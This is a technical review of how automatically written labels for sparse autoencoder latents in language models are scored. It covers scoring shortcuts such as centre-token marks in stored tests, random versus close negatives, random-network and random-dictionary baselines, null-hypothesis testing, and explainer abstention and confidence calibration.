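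The stored tests for GPT-2 small usually contain 20 activating snippets and 5 inactive ones. The software cuts each activating snippet to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak usually falls on the ninth token, the centre. This was true of 91.3% of the activating snippets across 500 randomly chosen latents. Since the software marks the active tokens, the centre of an activating snippet nearly always has a mark. In inactive snippets, the software always marks the same few positions, which rarely include the centre.

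A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark, without using the label or the text, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Counting the marks works almost as well, at 0.969, because inactive snippets have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9. The language models that read both the label and the text, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838 on the same tests.

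These figures rely on marks that Chen reconstructed from the scoring code, since Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked. In an activating snippet, the code marks every token with at least 30% of the snippet's highest activation. In an inactive one, it resets a random-number generator to a fixed seed and draws a set number of positions. Chen had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia ran, but an error there would change only the positions of the marks in inactive snippets. If those positions were random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would include the centre token about a fifth of the time, and the centre rule would drop to 0.880, which is not clearly better than the scorers. The counting rule doesn't depend on the positions, so its result wouldn't change.

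The current version of Delphi gives a different form of the cue by always marking the same position in inactive snippets. A rule that checks this position scored 0.978 on items that Chen built with Delphi. Delphi also reused a random seed, so the explainer had already read 10 of the 50 test examples for each latent. In the earlier example, a theme is true of 30% of all snippets and, by luck, of 80% of those the explainer read. If all 50 test examples are activating snippets, this overlap means the theme fits 40% of them, and its expected balanced accuracy rises from 0.5 to (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55. With 50 inactive snippets, such a label would reach 0.60 about one time in six.

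A scorer that answered from the marks would give high fuzzing scores to unsupported labels, but Chen didn't show that any scorer does this. In the tests for 50 latents, the centre rule gives the wrong answer on 16 of each scorer's items. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating snippets without a centre mark and rejected all 5 inactive snippets with one, so they rarely followed the rule, though 16 items are too few to be sure. Scores also tended to be higher for latents on which the counting rule did well, which could mean that the scorers noticed the number of marks or that these latents have clearer activations. The random labels of Paulo and colleagues suggest that the scorer didn't rely on the marks, at least in that version of the test, because their median fuzzing score of 0.51 would otherwise have been much higher.

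A scorer trained on such data is a greater concern. Chen trained a small model on the stored snippets to predict which tokens were active. A version given no label scored 83% as high as the version given one.

Shuffling the labels among latents shows how well a scorer can do from the items alone. Chen cut new windows of 64 tokens from web text, with the peak activation at a random position, and had Jev, a commercial model, predict the activations. Jev's mean simulation score over 49 latents was 0.331 with the latents' own labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both scorers used the labels.

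This control checks only the average, so it can't show whether any single label is supported. A researcher could extend it by testing one latent's snippets with its own label and the labels of 20 other latents. A worthless label would score highest only about one time in 21.

Jev scored higher, at 0.478, on the snippets with centred peaks. Those snippets were also shorter and included a larger share of activating examples, so the centring cue may not explain the whole gap. The latents ranked similarly on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen's planned test didn't show that the cue changes which latents look best.

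Simulation scores have a related weakness if the test mixes a neuron's strongest excerpts with random ones, as OpenAI's did. The correlation pools all tokens, so a prediction earns credit for picking the right excerpts even if it can't pick the right tokens within them. Let $T$ be the sum, over all tokens, of the squared difference between a token's activation and the overall mean, and let $W$ be the same sum with the mean of the token's own excerpt in place of the overall mean. A prediction that never varies within an excerpt can then score at most

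$$\eta = \sqrt{1 - \frac{W}{T}} .$$

On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. A label can get part of this score by naming the subject of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly, even if the neuron responds to something else in them.

### Random and close negatives

Even without such cues, a test can be too easy. Suppose that legal texts make up 2% of all snippets, and that a latent is active only on the one in 40 legal snippets that concern leases. The label "legal language" fits every activating snippet and about 2% of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99. "Clauses about leases" would score 1.00, but the difference is hard to detect with 100 random inactive snippets. Yet the latent is inactive on 39 of every 40 snippets that fit the broader label. If all the inactive snippets in the test came from other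 legal texts, "legal language" would score 0.5.

Random negatives, meaning inactive snippets drawn from the whole corpus, expose a label that fits nearly all text, but they miss one that is far too broad for the latent yet fits little of the corpus. An invented theme can go undetected for the same reason. Suppose a latent is active on arbitrary words in contracts and the explainer labels it "expressions of obligation in contracts". A lenient scorer accepts most contracts and rejects almost everything else, so the label scores well even though the obligation theme is invented. Testing the label on contract passages where the latent is inactive would reveal the error.

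EleutherAI recognised in 2024 that random counterexamples are weak evidence about a label's precision, and proposed drawing counterexamples from latents with similar decoder directions. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use close negatives, which are similar sentences that don't activate the latent, to test whether a label separates the latent's examples from related text. They report that these negatives falsify labels more effectively and expose biases in existing labelling methods. They also improved the explainer's labels in two ways, by building each label from separate components, which suits a latent with several senses, and by refining it step by step along a branching tree of candidates.

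Whether a score exposes a poor label also depends on the measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. In a set of pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the label "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so its recall (the share of activating items that the label fits) is 1. Its precision (the share of fitting items that activate the neuron) is 0.5. "Dog" has the reverse problem, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67.

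Two tests based on this example check 18 measures. The Extra Labels test takes a correct description and doubles the set of inputs it fits by adding random ones. The Missing Labels test removes a random half of the fitting inputs. Both changes make the description worse, so a sound measure should give it a lower score. The table shows how often the score fell by more than 0.001 for real units in vision and language models.

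| Measure | Extra Labels | Missing Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 98.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 53.7% | 98.7% |
| AUC | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 60.3% | 87.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs sampled equally | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| F1 | 99.8% | 93.7% |

F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, passed both tests, as did ordinary correlation and three other measures. Balanced accuracy, AUC and correlation on mixed excerpts, which are the usual measures for detection and simulation, all failed. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing necessary for a reliable measure but not sufficient.

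They failed mostly on units that are rarely active, as a short calculation shows. If a perfect description fits a share $p$ of all inputs, doubling that share leaves recall at 1 and lowers precision to 0.5. F1 then falls from 1 to 2/3 whatever the value of $p$, while balanced accuracy becomes

$$1 - \frac{p}{2(1-p)} .$$

For $p = 0.05\%$, the rate of the lease latent, balanced accuracy falls by only 0.00025.

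Replacing balanced accuracy with F1 isn't enough to expose an unsupported label if the test still has equal numbers of activating and random inactive snippets. With 100 of each, the label "legal language" would produce about two false positives and an F1 of 0.99, but its F1 would be about 0.05 on snippets in their natural proportions. Testing a rare latent in natural proportions requires a very large sample, so using close negatives is often more practical.

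*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores each label in four ways. Clarity measures whether texts written from the label activate the unit more than ordinary texts do. For responsiveness, a judge model rates whether natural texts express the concept, and the score measures whether those that do activate the unit more than those that don't. Purity uses the same ratings to check whether texts that don't express the concept also activate the unit strongly. Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model under study write more about the concept.

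They applied these measures to published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer whose training had favoured high simulation scores. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth of descriptions by simulation score did only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. A strict cut-off on the simulation score would therefore have kept many descriptions whose neurons also activate strongly on unrelated text.

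### Accurate labels with low scores

An accurate label can also get a low score. Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of tokens and that a latent is active on one "the" in ten, spread evenly through the corpus, and on nothing else. The label "some occurrences of the word 'the'" is accurate and rules out 95% of tokens. But most inactive snippets of 32 tokens also contain a "the", so a scorer that follows the label gets a detection score of only about 0.61. The fuzzing score would be high if the wrong marks fell on random words, but about 0.5 if they fell on inactive uses of "the".

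Close negatives can create the same problem for a label with a qualifier. For "the word 'consideration', but only in contracts", a good close negative would use the word in its everyday sense. A scorer that overlooks the qualifier would accept both uses and give the label 0.5, even though the label is right. Borderline judgements of this kind are hard for small models. Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing the concept, and only 45% of those it rated as partly expressing it.

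Measures can also disagree about a label that is nearly right. One latent responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because a model that writes texts about belts seldom uses the idiom. Someone who relied on clarity alone might have discarded a useful label that needed only a few more words.

People who label latents by hand often add qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed hand-written labels for 722 latents from two models. Experts had added notes to 70 of them, and 39 of those notes contained such qualifications. A scorer given only the short label misses them, which may help explain why human labels have sometimes scored below automatic ones.

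The most common label in that collection, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 latents. McCann proposes testing whether a label can tell such latents apart by comparing texts that activate one latent with texts that activate only a similar one. A label equally true of both sets of texts would score about 0.5. McCann infers this score from the test's definition and hasn't measured it. "Plural nouns" could fail this test and still distinguish each latent's activating texts well from ordinary text.

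## What random baselines show

The shuffled-label control shows how well a scorer does without the right label. It uses real latents, so it can't show what the explainer does with examples that have nothing in common, or whether good scores depend on anything the model or the SAE has learned. Researchers can answer these questions by randomizing an earlier part of the procedure.

| What is random | Question |
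|---|---|
| The snippets that the explainer reads | Does the explainer invent themes? |
| The weights of the language model | Does a good score show that the model learned something? |
| Part of the SAE | Does SAE training matter for the score? |

Random snippets are the only baseline that tests directly for invented themes. Latents in a random network or a partly random SAE can still have real patterns, so a high score for one of their labels doesn't mean the label is unsupported.

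### Random snippets

In the cleanest design, a researcher draws 40 snippets at random, marks random tokens in each, and sends them to the explainer with the usual prompt. The right answer is to abstain, so the share of sets that get a theme measures how often the explainer invents one. The researcher then scores each theme on fresh snippets marked in the same way. Nothing distinguishes the "active" snippets from the "inactive" ones, so themes should score 0.5 on average. A higher average would mean that the test items contain clues to which snippets are "active". The spread of the scores shows how far a theme's score can fall from 0.5 by chance.

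Random marks look unnatural because a real latent often marks the same word or neighbouring tokens. An explainer might therefore abstain only because the marks are scattered. Taking one snippet from each of 40 different latents, with its original marks, would avoid this. The test should also include latents with clear patterns, since an explainer that always abstained would otherwise look perfect. A hundred random sets would be enough for a useful answer. If the explainer named a theme for all of them, the 95% lower bound on the true rate at which it names themes for random sets would be 97%.

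OpenAI's random-only scoring sounds similar, but there the random text served only to test a finished description.

Bolukbasi's team ran a version of the random-snippet test with people, who saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a close approximation with a language model as the explainer, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026). As a control for a larger experiment, they took trained Pythia models and replaced the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input, with random noise. They drew new noise for every occurrence of a token, so the word "black" had a different vector each time it appeared. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. The latents could respond only to the noise, not to the words, so the explainer was in effect reading random snippets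 with natural-looking marks.

The paper's appendices include 19 of these latents from Pythia 6.9B, and the explainer labelled every one. By the same calculation as before, this puts the true labelling rate at 85% or more. The rate reflects the prompt as much as the explainer, because the pipeline follows Paulo and colleagues, whose instructions give the explainer almost no room to abstain.

All 19 labels mainly describe parts of speech or punctuation. A typical one is "Prepositions and articles, occasionally conjunctions, that play a functional role in binding phrases". None names a topic such as travel or law, which fits the earlier calculation about chance themes. One label is close to an abstention, since it lists several kinds of word and adds that there is "no specific part of speech or grammatical function standing out as a prominent pattern".

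Sixteen of the 19 latents have a fuzzing score, here an AUC with a chance level of 0.5. The scores range from 0.39 to 0.57 and average 0.49, so scoring did expose these labels. The scores also suggest that the scorer wasn't relying on the number or position of the marks, the cue Chen found in Neuronpedia's stored tests, because doing so would probably have raised them.

Three of the 16 latents may have had a pattern. For each, all five printed snippets begin with the marker that opens a document. A trained model might still compute a token's position when its input is noise, so these latents could respond to tokens near the start of the input. Their labels describe parts of speech and don't mention position.

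### Random networks

The larger experiment asked whether labelling scores can tell a trained network from one that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three random versions of it:

- a version in which noise replaces every weight matrix, with the mean and variance of the original matrix;
- a version with the same replacement, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings;
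- the model as it was before the first step of training.

SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens for each version, at every layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the largest. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored labels for 100 latents sampled from each SAE.

On Pythia 6.9B, the average fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scores were also similar. For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed in larger models. SAEs trained on a billion tokens gave similar results for two of the models, as did dictionaries of different sizes for a third. The experiment covers only one family of models and one explainer.

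The random versions score well because they preserve token identity. Even if the embedding of "trainers" is random, it is the same at every occurrence, and random layers turn similar inputs into similar outputs. An SAE can therefore find a direction that separates "trainers" from other tokens. The label "the word 'trainers'" would be true and predict the latent's activity well, even though the network has learned nothing about trainers.

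Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this argument. Suppose that an input vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly zero values (one per concept or token, for example), the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

The random layer keeps the sparse values $z$ and changes only their directions, from $D$ to $WD$. An SAE that could recover $z$ from the input may therefore also recover it from the layer's output. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments a small random network sometimes made its input look even sparser. The researchers leave open whether random networks mostly preserve the sparse structure of language or add some of their own. Structure added by the network isn't enough for labels to predict activations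 from the text, because in the noise control the activations pass through the same kind of layers and no label can predict them.

Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, reported that labelling scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap's team points to its own smallest models as the closest match and suggests that larger dictionaries contain more specific latents, which are easier to score. With 64 latents per dimension, the dictionaries had about 33,000 latents for Pythia 70M and 262,000 for Pythia 6.9B. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary has room for a separate latent for each token. But on Pythia 1B, SAEs with two latents per dimension had fuzzing scores similar to those with 64, which is evidence against dictionary size as the main cause.

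Where the SAE takes its input may also matter. Anthropic trained its SAE on neurons in its one-layer model. Heap's SAEs used the residual stream, a running total of the token's embedding and each layer's output. A random network therefore carries the embedding forward even if its layers add only noise. This could help explain the contrast with the one-layer model, but not the gap between small and large Pythia models.

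### True patterns with poor labels

The latents of the random networks usually have a pattern, so the similar averages are not evidence that explainers invent themes. In a printed sample of nine such latents, three from each random version, each latent's three strongest snippets share the same active token. The explainer didn't always describe that token. It correctly labeled the latent for "papers" as being about written documents, but it labeled the latent for "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". This theme is invented, although the latent has about the simplest pattern possible.

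A second sample includes fuzzing scores. The latents in the table come from the random version of Pythia 6.9B that kept its trained embeddings.

| Shared by all five printed snippets | Opening of the label | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| "record" | "The token 'record' often refers to a document or collection of data" | 0.969 |
| Words ending in "unted", such as "haunted" | "The token 'ol' appears to be part of various words" | 0.926 |
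| "hand", mostly in "on the other hand" | "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand" | 0.917 |
| "weary" | "Common words and phrases used in everyday English" | 0.803 |
| "blind" | "Various nouns of different types, including objects, concepts" | 0.665 |

The label about "ol" is wrong for every printed snippet but still scores 0.926. It also mentions suffixes, and "unted" is the end of a word, so the scorer may have accepted marked word endings and rejected marked whole words. The label for "weary" lists seven example words but not "weary" itself. For "hand", the scorer probably relied on the word and not on the false claim about physical objects. In each case the explainer missed or distorted a real pattern, and the fuzzing score often didn't reveal the error.

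Heap's team also looked for a measure that does separate trained networks from random ones. For each latent $i$, they took its strongest examples and computed the share $p_i(v)$ of its total activation that falls on each token $v$ of the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares,

$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\,\log p_i(v),$$

is zero for a latent that is active on a single token and grows as the activity spreads over more tokens. In trained models, entropy rises from layer to layer. In the random versions it tends to be lower, and it is high throughout in the noise control.

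High entropy alone could mean an abstract concept or noise, so the fuzzing score is needed to tell them apart. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and a high score. One latent in layer 20 of Pythia 6.9B is active on parts of surnames. Its entropy of 0.64 is near the top of the range for the printed noise latents (0.45 to 0.65), but its label scores 0.90. A high score for a pattern spread over so many different tokens is better evidence of something learned than a high score for a single word.

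### Random parts in the dictionary

Heap's team trained its SAEs normally, even on random networks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They used trained language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and kept parts of the SAE from learning. The three baselines restrict either the decoder directions or the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active:

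- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights keep their random starting values, and the SAE learns only activation thresholds and the decoder.

The labelling test used 200 latents from each version of the SAE. GPT-4o mini read up to 15 of a latent's strongest snippets and wrote a label, and a second copy of the model used the label to classify 50 activating and 50 random inactive snippets. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The paper's summary gives 0.87 for its baselines, and its main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.

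A label describes when a latent is active, and the encoder can still learn this when the decoder is soft-frozen. The small gap is therefore weaker evidence about labels than it appears. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so learning when latents should be active mattered a great deal.

The 30% are still too many to be luck, because a scorer that guessed would get at least 70 of 100 answers right only about once in 25,000 tries. Some random directions in a trained model evidently pick out describable text, as the clustering that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT suggests. A label for one of these directions can describe the text accurately even though nobody trained the direction to respond to it.

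The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The rule permits

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

so the latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction that helps the reconstruction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent coming within 0.8 of a given direction is below $10^{-315}$, but this doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.6. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the reachable cosine to about 0.31. The accuracy with which a single latent could classify texts then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. They didn't report labelling scores for this version.

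The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is also too strong for the other measures. Across three random seeds, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classifying texts and in 20 of 30 on editing facts in the model. The labelling test was run only once. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages of 200 latents has a standard error of 0.01, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 could be real but can't be measured precisely.

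In a separate experiment, researchers trained four types of SAE on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare. All four types explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. If SAEs on language models behave similarly, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a rarely active latent corresponds to anything in the model. But the vectors contain no text, so the experiment can't show what labels such latents would get.

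Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that, as a minimum test, any new type of SAE should clearly beat the baselines.

### Dead salmon and null hypotheses

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested a very large number of spots without correcting for that number, so some passed by chance.

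*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same weakness, since several of its methods produce plausible explanations for random networks. Its remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against an explicit null hypothesis, which is a version of the system without the mechanism that the explanation describes. The researcher applies the whole method to $B$ such versions and computes

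$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1},$$

where $T$ is the score on the real system and $T_b$ is the score on version $b$. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 null versions are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper demonstrates the test on probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions.

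A third test used probes to predict the location of places from their names. In Pythia 160M, probes on the token embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the final layer's output explained about 38% when all the layers had random weights. This agrees with Heap's explanation that random layers preserve much of what the embeddings contain. Probes on the trained layers did better than probes on the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

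How unusual a label's score is depends on the null it is compared with. One latent in layer 28 of the trained Pythia 6.9B has five printed snippets that all mention Procter & Gamble, but its label, which scores 0.713, is about "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words". None of the 16 scored noise latents reaches that score, so $\hat{p} = 1/17 \approx 0.06$ against the noise control. Of the ten latents printed for layers 0 to 16 of the random network with trained embeddings, seven score at least 0.713, which gives $\hat{p} = 8/11 \approx 0.73$. These values only illustrate the method, because the samples are tiny and the layers differ. The label probably predicts some of the latent's activity, but its score is ordinary for the random network, and neither comparison shows that the label misses the company's name.

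Some of the nulls the paper lists are poorly suited to labels. For example, if the activations are randomly rotated, a new SAE could learn the rotated directions, and its latents would be active on the same snippets as before.

Testing every latent also raises the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study, because with so many tests some labels can pass by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, reaching a $\hat{p}$ that small would take more than 327,000 null scores. Corrections that limit the share of false positives among the labels that pass are less strict.

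Random baselines also don't address the problem that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers more basic. In its example, two parts of a system, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either copy is on. Removing either part alone changes nothing, so "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" both fit. Distinguishing them requires switching on one part while the input is off. Close negatives can similarly help distinguish between labels such as "legal language" and "clauses about leases", which can both beat every random baseline.

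The paper also answers five other positions. Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems without more statistics, but the paper notes that many of the proposed improvements, including random baselines, are themselves statistical. Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits, but in the example with A and B, two explanations are equally simple. Those who believe that a network implements one true algorithm still need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. A fourth group would treat explanations as descriptive statistics of the network. The paper accepts this for claims about what the network does, but not for claims about what would happen if someone changed the network. A fifth group judges explanations by their practical usefulness, but the paper replies that a test of usefulness without a null can also give false positives.

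The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses. This exemption covers labels used only to find latents worth a closer look, but not labels that support a published claim about what a model has learned.

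## Letting the explainer abstain or state its confidence

The explainer in Heap's noise control labelled all 19 printed latents, but its instructions gave it almost no alternative. Some newer prompts let an explainer answer that it found no pattern, or instruct it to rate how well the evidence supports its label. Researchers have added these options more often than they have tested them.

### The option to answer "Uninterpretable"

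Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, use one of the most explicit prompts of this kind. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model in which each layer divides its work among 128 subnetworks. They trained SAEs with about a million latents on three of the layers, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label up to 2,000 latents per subnetwork in one layer.

For each latent, GPT-5.5 receives ten activating contexts with their activation strengths. Five are the strongest, and the other five are sampled at random from the rest. The team added the random ones because the strongest contexts were often so similar that the explainer described their literal wording. GPT-5.5 also receives the ten tokens the latent most promotes, the ten it most suppresses, and a note on what latents at that depth usually respond to.

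The explainer answers with a short phrase and a confidence rating. A High rating is for coherent, repeated and specific evidence, Medium is for a plausible reading of partial or noisy evidence, and Low is for a tentative label. If neither the contexts nor the output tokens make sense, the explainer must answer "Uninterpretable" and rate its confidence Low. The prompt ends with the rule "Do not fabricate coherence" and a warning that forcing a label is worse than abstaining.

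Some of the other instructions encourage abstention and some discourage it. The explainer must reject any hypothesis that a single example contradicts, which would rule out most labels for a latent whose weaker activations are messy. But if the contexts and the output tokens suggest different themes, the explainer is told to choose the clearer one, so a chance theme could come from either.

Zhuo and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5.5 answered "Uninterpretable". They also give no detection or fuzzing scores and don't compare the confidence ratings with any measure of accuracy. Their prompt is therefore evidence of what researchers now do, but not of whether it works. One of their results loosely limits the share of abstentions. A judge model classified 86.7% of the labels for one subnetwork as concerning Java development, so at most 13.3% of those latents can have been labeled "Uninterpretable",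 provided that the team included abstentions in the count. For another subnetwork, which specializes in arithmetic and polynomials, the same reasoning gives a limit of 40.9%. The true share could be zero in both cases.

An explainer may not follow the instructions in its prompt. In *InversionView* (2024), Claude 3 had to describe what a set of inputs had in common, and the prompt repeated in different words that the pattern must fit every input. Claude still sometimes wrote that a pattern "always" held when one of the inputs contradicted it. An abstention doesn't always indicate doubt either. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a language model's abstention can be an artefact of the prompt. Measuring the effect of the "Uninterpretable" option would require giving the same explainer the same latents with and without it.

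### Two ways to get abstention wrong

An explainer that may abstain can err by labeling a latent that has no pattern or by abstaining on a latent that has one. The overall abstention rate doesn't measure how often either error occurs. For example, an explainer that abstained on a random 14% of latents would, on average, leave the share of unsupported labels unchanged.

Let $\pi$ be the share of latents with no pattern, $m$ the share of these that the explainer labels anyway, and $b$ the share of the other latents on which it abstains. If every label for a latent with a pattern is right, the share of unsupported labels among those published is

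$$U = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-b)} .$$

Suppose that 20% of latents have no pattern, and that the explainer abstains on half of these and on 5% of the rest. It then publishes unsupported labels for 10% of all latents and correct labels for 76%, so $U$ is 0.10/0.86, or about 12%. Without abstention, $U$ would be 20%. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, abstention would prevent about 1,640 unsupported labels and lose about 655 correct ones.

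The benefit depends heavily on $\pi$, even when the two error rates stay the same.

| Latents with no pattern | Unsupported labels, no abstention | Unsupported labels, with abstention | Abstentions that lose a real pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.7% | 66% |
| 20% | 20% | 11.6% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 34.5% | 9% |

If patternless latents are rare, most abstentions are mistakes, even though the explainer abstains on only one in twenty latents that have a pattern. An abstention rule that works well on one SAE could therefore do more harm than good on another.

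The random-snippet test measures $m$. To measure $b$, a researcher can use latents for which another explainer has already written labels that score well on fresh snippets. Both rates would probably look better than they are, because random snippets are likely to be more obviously unrelated than a noisy latent's snippets, and latents with high-scoring labels have unusually clear patterns.

Neither test includes latents whose pattern doesn't show in the snippets, such as the one that makes Gemma write words about reputation. For these, the explainer should answer "no pattern found in these examples", because "Uninterpretable" would be too strong a conclusion from the snippets alone.

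### When a label is worth publishing

How much abstention is desirable depends on what a wrong label costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a label is right, $g$ the value of publishing a right label and $c$ the cost of publishing a wrong one. If withholding the label is worth nothing either way, publishing is better when

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{c}{g+c} .$$

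A wrong label does little harm to someone who uses labels only to search for latents and reads the snippets before relying on them. With $c = g/4$, any label with a probability above 0.2 of being right is worth publishing. Wrong labels can do real damage when someone uses them to decide which latents to switch off. With $c = 4g$, the threshold is 0.8.

In the example with 20% patternless latents, a label from an explainer that never abstains is right with probability 0.8. At $c = 4g$, publishing all the labels gains nothing, because the harm from the wrong ones cancels out the value of the right ones. When the explainer can abstain, the probability that a label is right rises to 0.88, and publishing the remaining labels in a dictionary of 16,384 latents is worth about 5,900$g$.

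The rule treats labels as either right or wrong, although many are partly right. It also assumes that abstaining does no harm, which is doubtful if people read "Uninterpretable" as a reason to ignore the latent.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a method for suppressing latents that respond to artefacts in medical records, such as formatting or traces of the removal of patients' names. A wrong label could lead the method to suppress medically relevant information. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite therefore labelled each latent three times, and the method suppressed a latent only if all three runs labelled it an artefact and none linked it to mortality. Of the latents that at least one run had labelled an artefact, only 44% to 51% met this standard. Using a single run would have suppressed many more latents.

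### Confidence ratings and calibration

Applying the publishing rule requires an estimate of $p$, and the explainer's confidence rating is the easiest one to get. Ratings are calibrated if they match how often the labels are right, so that 80% of the labels given a confidence of 80% are right, for example. If the ratings are "High", "Medium" and "Low", a researcher can estimate a probability for each by testing a sample of labels on fresh snippets. Suppose that 90% of High labels, 70% of Medium ones and 40% of Low ones are right. With $c = g$, the threshold is 0.5, so both High and Medium labels are worth publishing. With $c = 3g$, it is 0.75, so only High labels are. The researcher has to leave abstentions out of these percentages, because the prompt used by Zhuo and colleagues tells the explainer to rate them Low too.

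No published study seems to have compared explainers' confidence ratings with detection or fuzzing scores. The nearest evidence concerns models that explain their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low, and measured how much each explanation helped another model predict the first model's behaviour. The ratings predicted how much the explanations helped for the leading commercial models, but smaller open models showed no consistent trend. The ratings didn't predict whether the answers were correct.

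If that result carries over to latents, it is mildly encouraging, because a detection score also measures how well an explanation helps a model predict something. But the models rarely gave the low rating, and an explainer that did the same would rate many labels Medium or High when they deserve Low.

Explainers may also be overconfident, because they rate a label against the snippets they have just read, and a theme that fits those snippets by chance looks as well supported as a real one.

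Agreement between repeated runs has the same weakness. In the clinical study, the explainer was given the ten snippets that activated a latent most strongly. If a theme fits those ten by chance, all three runs may produce it. The available categories also included "other" but none for a latent without a pattern. Agreement among different explainers, which Kim and colleagues show to their human experts, guards against the quirks of one model but not against misleading snippets. Giving each run a different sample of snippets would be a better check, since a theme that fits one sample by chance is unlikely to fit them all.

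### Testing for a pattern before writing a label

A researcher can also decide whether a latent deserves a label before any explainer writes one. One way is the intruder test, which comes from research on topic models, algorithms that sort the words of a large collection of documents into groups. Chang and colleagues introduced the test in 2009. They showed people words from one such group with an outsider mixed in, as in "violin, cello, invoice, oboe, flute" (a made-up example). If people can pick out the outsider, the group is coherent, even if nobody has a name for it. Other researchers later used the test on word vectors.

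*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* applies the idea to latents, using text snippets in place of words. The judge sees five 32-token snippets and picks the intruder, which activates other latents but not this one. The other four activate the latent, all at strengths from the same tenth of its range. A judge who guesses at random is right 20% of the time. Human judges averaged 64% accuracy on 105 latents, and 78% when the activating snippets came from the strongest tenth.

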